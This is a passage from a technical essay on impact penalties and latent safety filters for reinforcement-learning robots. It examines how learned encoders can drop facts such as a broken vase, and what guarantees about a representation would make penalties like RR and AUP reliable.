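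The same error can affect an impact penalty. If the model's training data includes no breaking vases, the model may predict that a broken vase will be whole again a moment later, and RR would then measure no loss. Klassen and colleagues list a similar case for symbolic planners, in which a learned model wrongly rules out a side effect and the person setting the goal relies on the model.

Seo and colleagues address this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the networks disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold set on ordinary data, the filter avoids the action. They tested this on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter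 also overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished.

A designer could add a term for the networks' disagreement to an impact penalty without needing labels for each harm. But the disagreement depends only on the latent and the action. If the encoder merges two states, the disagreement is the same in both for any given action, so the term can't detect what the encoder has left out.

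### Facts the sensors don't show

An encoder can also lack a fact because the robot's sensors never recorded it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two such cases. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but don't show beforehand that it is coming.

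To study estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm could lift the pan to keep the wax from getting hotter than the 72°C limit. They trained one filter on color images alone and another on color and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the color-only filter failed to lift the pan 85% of the time, while the filter with infrared lifted it every time.

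The color-only filter sometimes reacted too late. It also often intervened while the wax was still below the limit but chose an action that left the pan on the hotplate, because its world model hadn't learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk. An impact penalty also needs a model of how actions change the risk.

A third filter received only color images in use, but its world model had to reconstruct the infrared images as well during training. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. This is encouraging for the view that people should specify what a representation keeps, because the designers named a relevant quantity, supplied a sensor for it during training, and got the right behavior from a robot without that sensor. However, the robot couldn't tell how hot the wax was, and it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than it did with the infrared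 filter.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to detect an estimation gap before deployment. Let Y be the safety label and X the observation. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives a number between 0, when the observation says nothing about safety, and 1, when it settles the question. To estimate this, the researchers train a simple linear classifier on the encoded observation and measure how well its probabilities match the labels.

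For the wax, color images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Their ordinary accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, but accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 87% of images are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 87% of the time without detecting any failures.

The diagnostic gives only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the encoder stores the fact in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The wax data came from only 40 recorded runs, with a tenth used for the final evaluation. The third filter scored just 0.15, lower than the color-only filter, although it lifted the pan every time. The score measures whether the encoded observation reveals the present danger, not whether the model has learned which actions reduce it. The main limit is that someone has to supply the label Y, so designers can test for a fact, such as the presence of a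 vase, only if they have already thought of it.

The prediction-gap experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, which the robot was not supposed to spill on the table. Color images were enough to recognize a spill, with a normalized score of 0.962, but they didn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only color images gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

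An impact penalty with inaction rollouts faces the same difficulty with delayed harms. Predicting these harms requires a latent that records broken vases and spilled rice and also records their causes, such as a full bottle or a loose shelf, before anything happens.

Kim and colleagues reduced the risk by recalibrating the filter. They recorded 50 spills and set the threshold so that the filter would let through about 12% of movements that cause a spill. The color-only and touch-equipped robots then each spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the touch-equipped robot poured 60% of the time and the color-only robot 18%. Calibration can therefore compensate for missing information by making the filter block more harmless actions, but it requires recorded examples of the harm.

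### A block in the image but not in the latent

Mootz and colleagues directly tested what an encoder discards from the sensor data. This is closer to the dispute over impact penalties than the wax and rice experiments, which are about what the sensors record. They simulated a ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze to a goal, and in each episode they placed an extra block at a random position. Only two 64×64-pixel camera images showed the block, since the robot's other sensors gave just the ball's position and velocity.

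Each action consisted of five pushes on the ball. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and labeled an action hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards, and safe otherwise.

They then compared three ways of giving a filter the information it needs:

- In the first design, the filter uses the planner's own latent. The world model learns to predict its next latent and to recover the actions taken, and never sees the safety labels. A separate classifier learns the labels from the finished latent.
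- In the second, the world model also has to predict the safety labels during training. The resulting latent is the jointly trained latent.
- In the third, the planner's world model stays as it is, and a separate encoder learns from the images and the safety labels alone. Its output is the safety latent.

Mootz and colleagues measure how well a latent separates safe actions from hazards by grouping similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every hazard in the data must also refuse these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

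Suppose a log from the vase grid contains 1,000 moves. In 10 of them the robot breaks the vase, in 90 it enters the center when the vase is already broken, and in the other 900 it goes elsewhere. If the cells record only position and action, each cell for entering the center contains both harmful and harmless moves. The overlap is 90 of the 990 safe moves, or about 9%. If the latent also records whether the vase is broken, the overlap is 0.

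Overlap doesn't show which fact is missing, and it depends on how finely the latents are grouped. The planner latent had an overlap of about 0.97 with 100 groups, but about 0.85 with 200. The researchers therefore added a more specific test using 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and proposed action, but the block's position differs, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and allows it in the safe one, which it can do only if it has information about the block.

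For a fair comparison, they set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of all hazards.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Reachable goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

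The planner latent kept almost no information about the block. In it, the two scenes of a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as unrelated scenes. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The fiber argument predicts such matching decisions for a merged latent, and here the merge came from ordinary training without a reward.

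This result is also stronger than is needed for the fiber argument, because the block affects the task. It stops the ball, so keeping it would have improved the model's predictions whenever the two collided. The encoder left it out anyway, perhaps because collisions with the block were too rare in the random data to affect the training loss much. Trained encoders may therefore merge more states than a strict criterion such as bisimulation allows, and may leave out a harm even if it sometimes affects the task.

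The third row shows how an average can mislead. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter on the planner latent accepted 15% of those due to the block. Its overall rate stayed near 2% because it did better on the walls. A side-effect test that reports only an average score could hide a whole class of harm in the same way.

The second design did little better than the first, even though its training included the labels. This casts doubt on whether adding a term to the training loss can make an encoder keep a specific fact. Kim and colleagues' infrared training did help, but an infrared image gives the encoder far more to learn from than a single safe-or-unsafe label. Mootz and colleagues also tried only one weight for the extra term and trained the joint model only once, so a stronger term might have worked.

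The separate encoder clearly did best, separating most of the pairs. With this encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, while collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because this encoder also had a different network design from the other two. But it used only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the planner latent, so a lack of space alone doesn't explain why the planner latent lost the block.

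These results come from one environment and one world model. The block is an obstacle that the ball can't damage, so the experiment tests whether a latent keeps a safety-relevant object, not whether it keeps a side effect. The results are still some evidence for giving AUP's auxiliary reward and its value function their own encoder. But in this experiment that encoder learned from labeled hazards, which a general penalty doesn't have.

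### Would a capable agent keep the distinctions anyway?

All these systems are small. A much more capable agent might have a detailed picture of the world, including people, vases and drinking water, whatever its designers did. A reader argued this in a comment on TurnTrout's post. A useful agent, the reader wrote, won't give any weight to the air it displaces, because displacing air doesn't affect its goals. But if people matter to its plans, perhaps because they could get in its way, its representation will give them a lot of weight. The reader concluded that this would provide "an useful impact measure for free".

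The argument is plausible when people can obstruct or help the agent. An agent that has to predict whether someone will switch it off needs to represent that person's location and intentions, but not necessarily everything that matters to them. When the factory robot pours solvent down a drain, a neighbor whose water is poisoned may behave the same as one whose water is clean until the robot's task ends. The robot can therefore represent the neighbor in detail without distinguishing the two cases.

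Agents built for many tasks will need to keep more information. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), proves a formal version of this intuition. The theorem concerns an agent that can pursue any goal from a large set. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "reach this state, then take this action, then arrive in that state", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

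Under these conditions, someone who only observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out how the environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp 70% of the time. The agent can meet its goal either by starting with one action and then lighting the lamp at most k times in 100 presses, or by starting with another action and lighting it more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome is more likely. As k increases, a competent agent changes its first action near k = 70, which reveals the probability. With n = 101, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for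 one that succeeds only half as often as it could.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot, because that robot has only one goal. Going straight through the center of the 3×3 grid is optimal for deliveries whether doing so breaks the vase or the vase is unbreakable. Nobody could tell from the robot's choices which kind of vase it was trained with, so its policy doesn't have to contain any information about whether vases break. Training the robot on more goals would help only if some of them involved the vase.

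Another reason the theorem doesn't cover harms like a broken vase is that Richens and colleagues assume the agent can get from every state to every other, as the proof for AC-State does. The series of bets depends on this assumption because the agent has to repeat the same action in the same state many times. It can do this with a lamp but can't return a broken vase to its earlier state.

Rare harms are another exception. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, the formula with n = 101 and a perfect agent allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited competence or limited goals may never need to learn such unlikely transitions. They also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result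 of its next action doesn't need a world model.

Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals. The theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. For example, a robot whose goals depend only on its observed position could be optimal without knowing anything about the vase.

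The capable-agent argument is therefore strongest for an agent that does many different jobs in the same place. A household robot that delivers boxes, dusts shelves and arranges flowers benefits from representing whether a vase is whole. Its representation may still leave out things that none of its jobs involve, and people are least likely to notice those omissions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even an agent meant for diverse tasks doesn't need a world model that captures every aspect of its environment.

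### Why knowing about a harm isn't enough

Even if a capable agent represents the vase, the penalty may ignore it, because the knowledge could lie in a part of the network that the penalty doesn't take as input. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

A designer could try to extract the hidden model with their method and compute RR from it. But to use the method, the designer has to query the agent with goals defined in terms of particular states. A designer who never asks about states with a broken vase won't recover the probability of breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' formula for RR also averages over a given set of states, which the designer or the encoder has to supply first.

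AUP's penalty can fail to reflect a fact that the agent's state includes. If the robot in the 3×3 grid receives the full state, including the vase, but the only auxiliary reward is "be at the goal cell", the penalty is the same as with the position-only latent. The robot again breaks the vase at every β at which it moves. It can predict that the vase will break, but neither its reward nor its penalty depends on that.

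A latent can also encode a fact so faintly that a penalty barely responds to it. In Mootz and colleagues' jointly trained latent, the two scenes of a pair were 0.011 times as far apart as unrelated scenes. If unrelated scenes were a distance of 1 apart and a whole and a broken vase were 0.011 apart, breaking the vase would incur only about 1% of the full penalty under the distance-based variant of RR. At 0.88, the relative distance in the safety latent, it would incur about 59%. The classifier on the jointly trained latent still separated a tenth of the pairs because its training could use labels to amplify small but important differences, whereas RR has no such labels.

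## What would have to be proved about a representation

Experiments like the ball-and-block experiment show whether one encoder kept one labeled fact. To trust an impact penalty with harms nobody has labeled, a designer would need a guarantee about the encoder that doesn't depend on testing for each harm. The table lists four possible guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest. The derivations for AUP and RR below are new, although several start from published theorems.

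| What the encoder preserves | What the designer gets | May it merge the whole and the broken vase? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the task | No protection against side effects | Yes |
| The Q-values of each listed auxiliary reward | AUP gives the same penalty on the latent as on the full state | Yes, unless a listed reward depends on the vase |
| The value of the unstated true reward, to within W in every fiber | The latent hides a loss of at most W | Only if losing the vase costs at most W |
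| The value of every possible reward | The latent hides no change that the agent can cause and the sensors show | No |

### The value of the task

*Proper Value Equivalence* considers a state with two parts, x and y, where the value of every policy under consideration depends only on x. A model can then give y any dynamics, even wrong ones, without making planning any worse. In the 3×3 grid, x is the robot's position and y is the condition of the vase, so a model could predict that a broken vase becomes whole again when the robot leaves the center. Its delivery values would be correct, but undiscounted RR computed with this model would be zero for entering the center, even though the model's state includes the vase.

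Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, bound the cost of merging states that are similar but not identical. If an episode has H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

Hη_R + ½H²η_P.

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and η_P is the largest difference between their probabilities of moving into each fiber, summed over the fibers. For the delivery task, the two vase states differ in neither respect, so the bound is zero, the best possible result for the position-only encoder.

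### The Q-values of listed auxiliary rewards

AUP depends on the optimal Q-values of its auxiliary rewards. If states that share a latent have the same optimal Q-values for every auxiliary reward, then each Qᵢ∗ is a function of the latent, and the AUP penalty computed from the latent equals the one computed from the full state.

A learned encoder will meet this condition only approximately. Suppose each learned value Q̂ᵢ(φ(s), a) lies within ε of the true value Qᵢ∗(s, a). The two Q-values that AUP compares can be wrong by ε in opposite directions, so their difference can be wrong by 2ε. Taking absolute values and averaging over the rewards can't make this error larger. With λ for the weight that Turner and colleagues put on the penalty (β in the earlier formulas), this gives

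error in the penalty ≤ 2λε

at each step. Over a whole run, the discounted errors add up to at most 2λε/(1 − γ), or 20λε when γ is 0.9.

In the full-state vase grid, the AUP penalty on the first move was 5.45λ for entering the center and 0.405λ for the detour. The learned penalties keep this order as long as ε is below about 1.26. "Vase intact" is worth 10 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. If the latent leaves out the vase, both states get the same estimate. The best single estimate is 5, so ε is at least 5. The bound then allows an error of 10λ, which is the entire penalty for breaking the vase if "vase intact" is the only auxiliary reward.

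A designer could estimate how much of ε comes from merging by replacing the task reward in Kandemir and Çelikok's formula with an auxiliary reward. In a 20-step episode, if merged states differ by at most 0.01 in auxiliary reward and 0.001 in transitions, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the auxiliary reward is "vase intact" and the latent records only position, merged states can differ in reward by η_R = 1. The bound is then no smaller than H, the most reward an episode can give, so it doesn't rule out any possible error.

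This guarantee also covers only the rewards on the list. If the only reward listed is "be at the goal cell", the position-only latent satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.

### The value of an unstated reward

Turner and colleagues hope that AUP will also protect a goal that isn't on the list. This goal, R_true, is a reward function that fully describes what people want from the agent in its environment, but nobody can write it down.

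Let V(s) be the optimal value of R_true in state s. For each fiber z, let M(z) be the highest value of V among its states, and let W(z) be the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose an action leads to state s, and the baseline is b. Then V(b) is at most M(φ(b)), and V(s) is at least M(φ(s)) − W(φ(s)), so

V(b) − V(s) ≤ [M(φ(b)) − M(φ(s))] + W(φ(s)).

The left side is the harm. The bracket depends only on the two latents, so a suitable penalty could respond to it. No penalty on the latent can respond to a loss within a fiber, which is at most W. If the agent can move from the best state in a fiber to the worst, it can cause the full loss of W without changing the latent. For example, if people value a whole vase at 1 per step, merging the two vase states hides a loss of 10. If they value it at 0.01 per step, the hidden loss is 0.1, which a designer might accept.

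Computing W requires R_true. The bisimulation metric, an established tool, replaces bisimulation's yes-or-no standard with a distance between states. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the distance between two states is at least the difference between their optimal values. The largest distance within a fiber would therefore be an upper bound on W, but the distance also depends on the reward.

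Turner and colleagues' theorem about reversible actions bounds W without requiring us to know R_true. If the agent can always get between any two states in a fiber within k steps, W is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for every reward between 0 and 1. For example, if a latent merges "lamp on" with "lamp off", and switching takes the robot five steps, the hidden loss is at most 4.1 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9. The theorem gives no useful bound for the vase, because the robot can't repair it.

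This bound concerns what the agent could still achieve if it later pursued R_true. It doesn't ensure that the agent will turn the lamp back on, so people would have to notice the dark room and correct the agent.

### Every possible reward

The strongest guarantee would preserve the optimal value of every state exactly under every reward function, which rules out merging any two states. If the reward is 1 for each step spent in a state s₁ and 0 elsewhere, an agent starting in any other state s₂ needs at least one step to reach s₁, so the optimal value of s₂ is at most γ times that of s₁. The two values differ, so the encoder has to keep the states separate.

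A designer who only wants to detect changes the agent makes can relax this requirement slightly. The encoder can drop differences that the agent can't influence, such as the weather, as long as they don't alter the effects of its actions. For example, a robot may have no control over whether an opaque bottle is full, but the encoder has to keep that information because it determines whether tipping the bottle spills rice.

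A similar limit applies to models. Only the true model meets the standard of Grimm and colleagues for all policies and all functions, so a network that cannot represent the true model cannot meet that standard.

Without rewards, bisimulation merges all states. Only its condition on transitions is left, and a single class containing every state meets that condition because every action leads into the class with probability 1. Researchers usually want the relation that merges the most states, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, and here that relation merges all of them. Likewise, under the bisimulation metrics in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the distance between any two states is zero if all rewards are equal.

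Learned systems can fail in similar ways. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) shows that training an encoder on a bisimulation metric can lead it to map every state to the same point. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an agent that chooses among abstractions by how well each predicts its own labels. An abstraction that merges too much predicts its few labels well, and the data the agent collects while using it never give the agent a reason to reject it.

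Something other than the dynamics therefore has to determine which states are different, such as a reward, a set of auxiliary goals, a label or the full observation. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses observations and no reward. Its criterion, kinematic inseparability, merges two states only if they have the same probabilities for the preceding state and action and for each next state. It doesn't collapse, because it compares individual next states rather than classes, and it merges states only where observations can't identify the true state. Allen and colleagues point out that the associated algorithm needs a limit on the number of abstract states in advance and has to learn how to reach each one, which is impractical in large environments.

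### Reaching a fiber and reaching a state

RR needs its own condition, because it uses reachabilities rather than Q-values. Let R(s; Z) be the reachability of a fiber Z from s, meaning the reachability of any state in it. An agent that gets to a particular state y in Z has also got to Z, possibly at an earlier step. So

R(s; Z) ≥ R(s; y) for every y in Z.

RR on the latent therefore overestimates what the agent can still reach. After breaking the vase, the robot can return to the fiber "at middle-left" but not to the state "at middle-left with the vase whole", so RR on the latent measures no loss of reachability.

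If the encoder isn't a bisimulation, the error can be even larger. Suppose the latent leaves out whether the robot is carrying a key. The training data include some runs in which the robot opened a locked door, so a model built on the latent may predict that the robot can reach the next room even after it has dropped the key down a drain.

For undiscounted RR, merging is safe when the agent can travel with certainty between any two states in a fiber. Reaching the fiber Z is then as good as reaching each state y in it, so R(s; Z) = R(s; y). The designer then only has to weight each fiber by the number of states in it, and the latent model has to predict moves between fibers correctly.

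So for both AUP and undiscounted RR, merging states is much less dangerous when the agent can get back and forth between them. Designers could therefore try to prove, without naming any harm, that the encoder never merges two states that the agent can bring about but can't get back and forth between. This condition is demanding because the encoder would have to represent every permanent scuff on the floor, and checking the condition requires access to the true states, for instance in a simulator.

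### An exact model of an unsafe system

Control theorists have proved related results for latent safety filters. The results closest to the fiber argument are in *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), which preceded the overlap measurements. The paper assumes a known safety function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A certificate is a function c of the latent that does not exceed h in any state the system can reach, so c(φ(x)) ≥ 0 guarantees h(x) ≥ 0.

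Their example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and a control input u. Both variables change continuously in time:

dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂.

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, but safety depends on both, with h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ for some positive ℓ. If a is negative, x₂ is unstable, so any deviation from zero grows.

Suppose a = −1, ℓ = 0.5, and x₁ and u both stay at 0. A system that starts with x₂ = 0 stays there, with h = 1. One that starts with x₂ = 0.1 becomes unsafe after about 3 time units, and after 5 its h is about −6.4 and still falling. In both cases the latent is 0 throughout. The latent model, "x₁ changes at rate u", is exactly right, so there is no prediction error to reveal the problem.

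No certificate exists for this system, because the certificate's value at latent 0 would have to be no higher than h in both runs, and h falls without limit in the second. Both runs also give identical data to any monitor that uses only the latent and the control inputs, even one that stores the whole history, so no such monitor can help, and the only remedy is to change what the encoder keeps.

The result requires that x₂ be completely hidden. If x₂ added even 0.01·x₂ to x₁'s rate of change, a monitor could compute x₂ from the model's prediction errors. But it would have to multiply those errors by 100, which would also multiply any measurement noise.

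It also requires that the harm have no limit. Mootz and colleagues replace ℓx₂ with a term that levels off at ℓ. The function c(z) = 1 − z − ℓ is then a valid certificate, although x₂ is still hidden and unstable. Breaking a vase is also a limited harm, so a certificate exists, but it may be useless. If the robot could have reached every square after breaking the vase, a valid certificate on the position-only latent has to treat every square as unsafe.

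### Model error and the fiber defect

The earlier theory concentrated on errors in the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, compare the true motion of the latent with the motion that the model predicts. The largest gap between them is e. On the latent model, the controller keeps a barrier function c from falling faster than α times its current value. If c changes by at most L per unit of distance in the latent space, then in the true system it stays above −Le/α, provided it starts there. The system is safe if no unsafe state maps to a latent where c is above −Le/α.

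Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two cars described by six numbers, the position and heading of each. A hand-chosen encoder keeps three numbers, which give the position of one car relative to the other and the heading of the car under control. The cars had to stay at least 4.5 units apart while a disturbance of size 1 pushed them together. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin for model error is 0.5, so they set the barrier at 5. In simulation, the controlled car reached its target without violating the 4.5 limit. The encoder drops the cars' absolute positions, which does no harm because safety depends only on the distance between them.

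Under the requirement about unsafe states, one unsafe state disqualifies its whole fiber, meaning every state that shares its latent. In the two-variable example, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so no region qualifies and the theorem doesn't apply.

Mootz and colleagues measure this problem instead of ruling it out. They choose a reference state x_z in each fiber and define the fiber defect as

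D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x in the fiber.

It is the most that true safety can fall below the reference while the latent stays the same. Their transfer bound combines it with the margin for model error:

h(x) ≥ c(φ(x)) − D(φ(x)) ≥ −(Le/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. The proof has three steps. By Lutkus and colleagues' argument, c stays above −Le/α. The designer has to choose c so that c(z) ≤ h(x_z) in each fiber, which means that the reference state is at least as safe as c indicates. Finally, the true state is at most D(z) less safe than the reference.

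The lower limit on h is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee safety by itself. The designer also has to raise the barrier by both margins and check that the controller can still enforce the raised barrier.

The two-variable system shows how much D can matter. With x₁ fixed at 0.5, ℓ = 0.5, b = 1 and x₂ starting between −0.5 and 0.8, the latent barrier is 0.5 for every value of a. If a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, the defect is 0.4, and true safety never falls below 0.1. At a = 0.5, true safety approaches zero in the worst case, and for smaller values of a the system can become unsafe.

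### Detectability

Mootz and colleagues prove that the defect is finite if the dynamics of the hidden part of the state contract, outside influences on that part are limited, and h doesn't change too steeply within a fiber. Contraction means that differences in the hidden part shrink steadily over time, so when outside influences are limited, the hidden part stays within a bounded range.

For linear systems, there is an exact condition for when a certificate is possible. Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of the state that never shows up in the measurements dies out by itself. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller using only the latent can stabilize a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through the encoder. Mootz and colleagues define a weaker condition for safety, calling h safety-detectable if it doesn't depend on any hidden mode that grows.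 Under some further conditions, including bounds on the visible part of the state, every suitable barrier transfers to the true system with a finite margin. If h does depend on such a mode, no continuous certificate exists. A designer who knows the system's equations can check this before training a policy or a barrier.

Their linear theorem excludes hidden modes that neither grow nor die out, and many side effects resemble these modes. A broken vase, for example, stays broken without getting worse. In such cases, designers would have to examine the fibers directly. Toso and colleagues' theorem does cover persistent modes in linear systems, and under it the encoder must keep them.

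### Learned encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues also applied their theory to a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 meters to either side of the center. Safety means staying on the track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity is enough for balancing, but it drops the cart's position. In two simulations with the same initial pole angle and different hidden cart states, the encoder produced identical latents throughout. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

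They then trained 60 encoders that compressed the four state variables to two numbers. All of them learned to predict how those two numbers change over time and to support imitation of an expert controller. Half also had to keep the cart's position recoverable by a linear readout. The cart left the track with one of the encoders that lacked this requirement, so the table excludes that encoder from every result except the position and imitation errors.

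| | Without position readout | With position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Imitation error | 1.00 N² | 1.00 N² |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders for which the transfer bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The estimated fiber defect completely separated the encoders that could support a guarantee from those that could not. Latent-model error, the usual measure of a world model's quality, did not predict which encoders could, and it was higher on average for those that did. Keeping the position in the representation did not make imitation worse.

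This supports the view that people should name the facts an encoder must keep. Adding safe-or-unsafe labels to the world model's training had helped little in the ball maze, but the cart encoders' task was easier. They received the true state instead of images, and their extra training signal was an exact position. All 59 carts in the comparison stayed on the track, so the last row measures what the theory could guarantee, not how safely the carts behaved. The defects are estimates from sampled states, and Mootz and colleagues don't treat them as certification.

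### What carries over to impact penalties

The result about monitors applies directly to RR and AUP when they are computed on a latent state. It also adds a point that the fiber argument doesn't make, which is that an accurate latent model does not keep these penalties from missing harms.

If V, the optimal value of R_true, replaces h and the reference is the best state in each fiber, the fiber defect equals W computed over reachable states only. A designer could also compute a separate defect for each auxiliary reward, using that reward's optimal value as h, to test whether the latent can support AUP for the listed goals.

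The main obstacle is that these theorems assume a known h, and general impact penalties exist because nobody can write an h that covers every harm. Measuring the defect also requires the true state. Mootz and colleagues point out in the overlap study that when harms are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a vase is broken, the defect equals 1 if even one fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. The defect therefore can't show that one encoder is better than another, so they counted overlap instead.

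A further obstacle is that the defect covers only states the system can reach under a fixed policy. If the delivery robot always takes the detour and starts with a whole vase, it never reaches a broken-vase state, and the defect of the position-only latent is 0. But an impact penalty is meant to make the robot choose the detour, so a guarantee for the penalty has to cover every policy the agent might try during training, including those that go through the center.

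The theory also assumes an encoder that processes one state at a time and whose output varies smoothly with that state. Mootz and colleagues leave open how to extend the theory to world models with memory or discrete latents, such as those used by the Dreamer agents.

### Facts the sensors never showed

The analysis so far treats the encoder as a function of the true state, but a real encoder receives only observations. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder of that observation gives them the same latent. Each fiber of the encoder therefore contains either all or none of the states that produce a given observation. The overlap study concludes that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information missing from the observation.

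A designer would therefore have to prove two things. The first is that states that produce the same sensor observation do not differ much in true value, since that variation sets a minimum for W that no training method can lower. The second is that the encoder does not add much to that minimum by merging states that look different. In the ball maze, the block was visible in the images and missing from the planner's latent, so a separate encoder could recover it. But when the factory robot pours solvent down a drain, its camera may show the same floor whether or not the solvent reaches a well.

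Memory helps with some of these cases. A robot that saw the vase break can remember it after the camera turns away, if its encoder takes past observations as input. But memory wouldn't help if no observation ever depended on whether the solvent reached the well, and the designer would have to add a sensor there.
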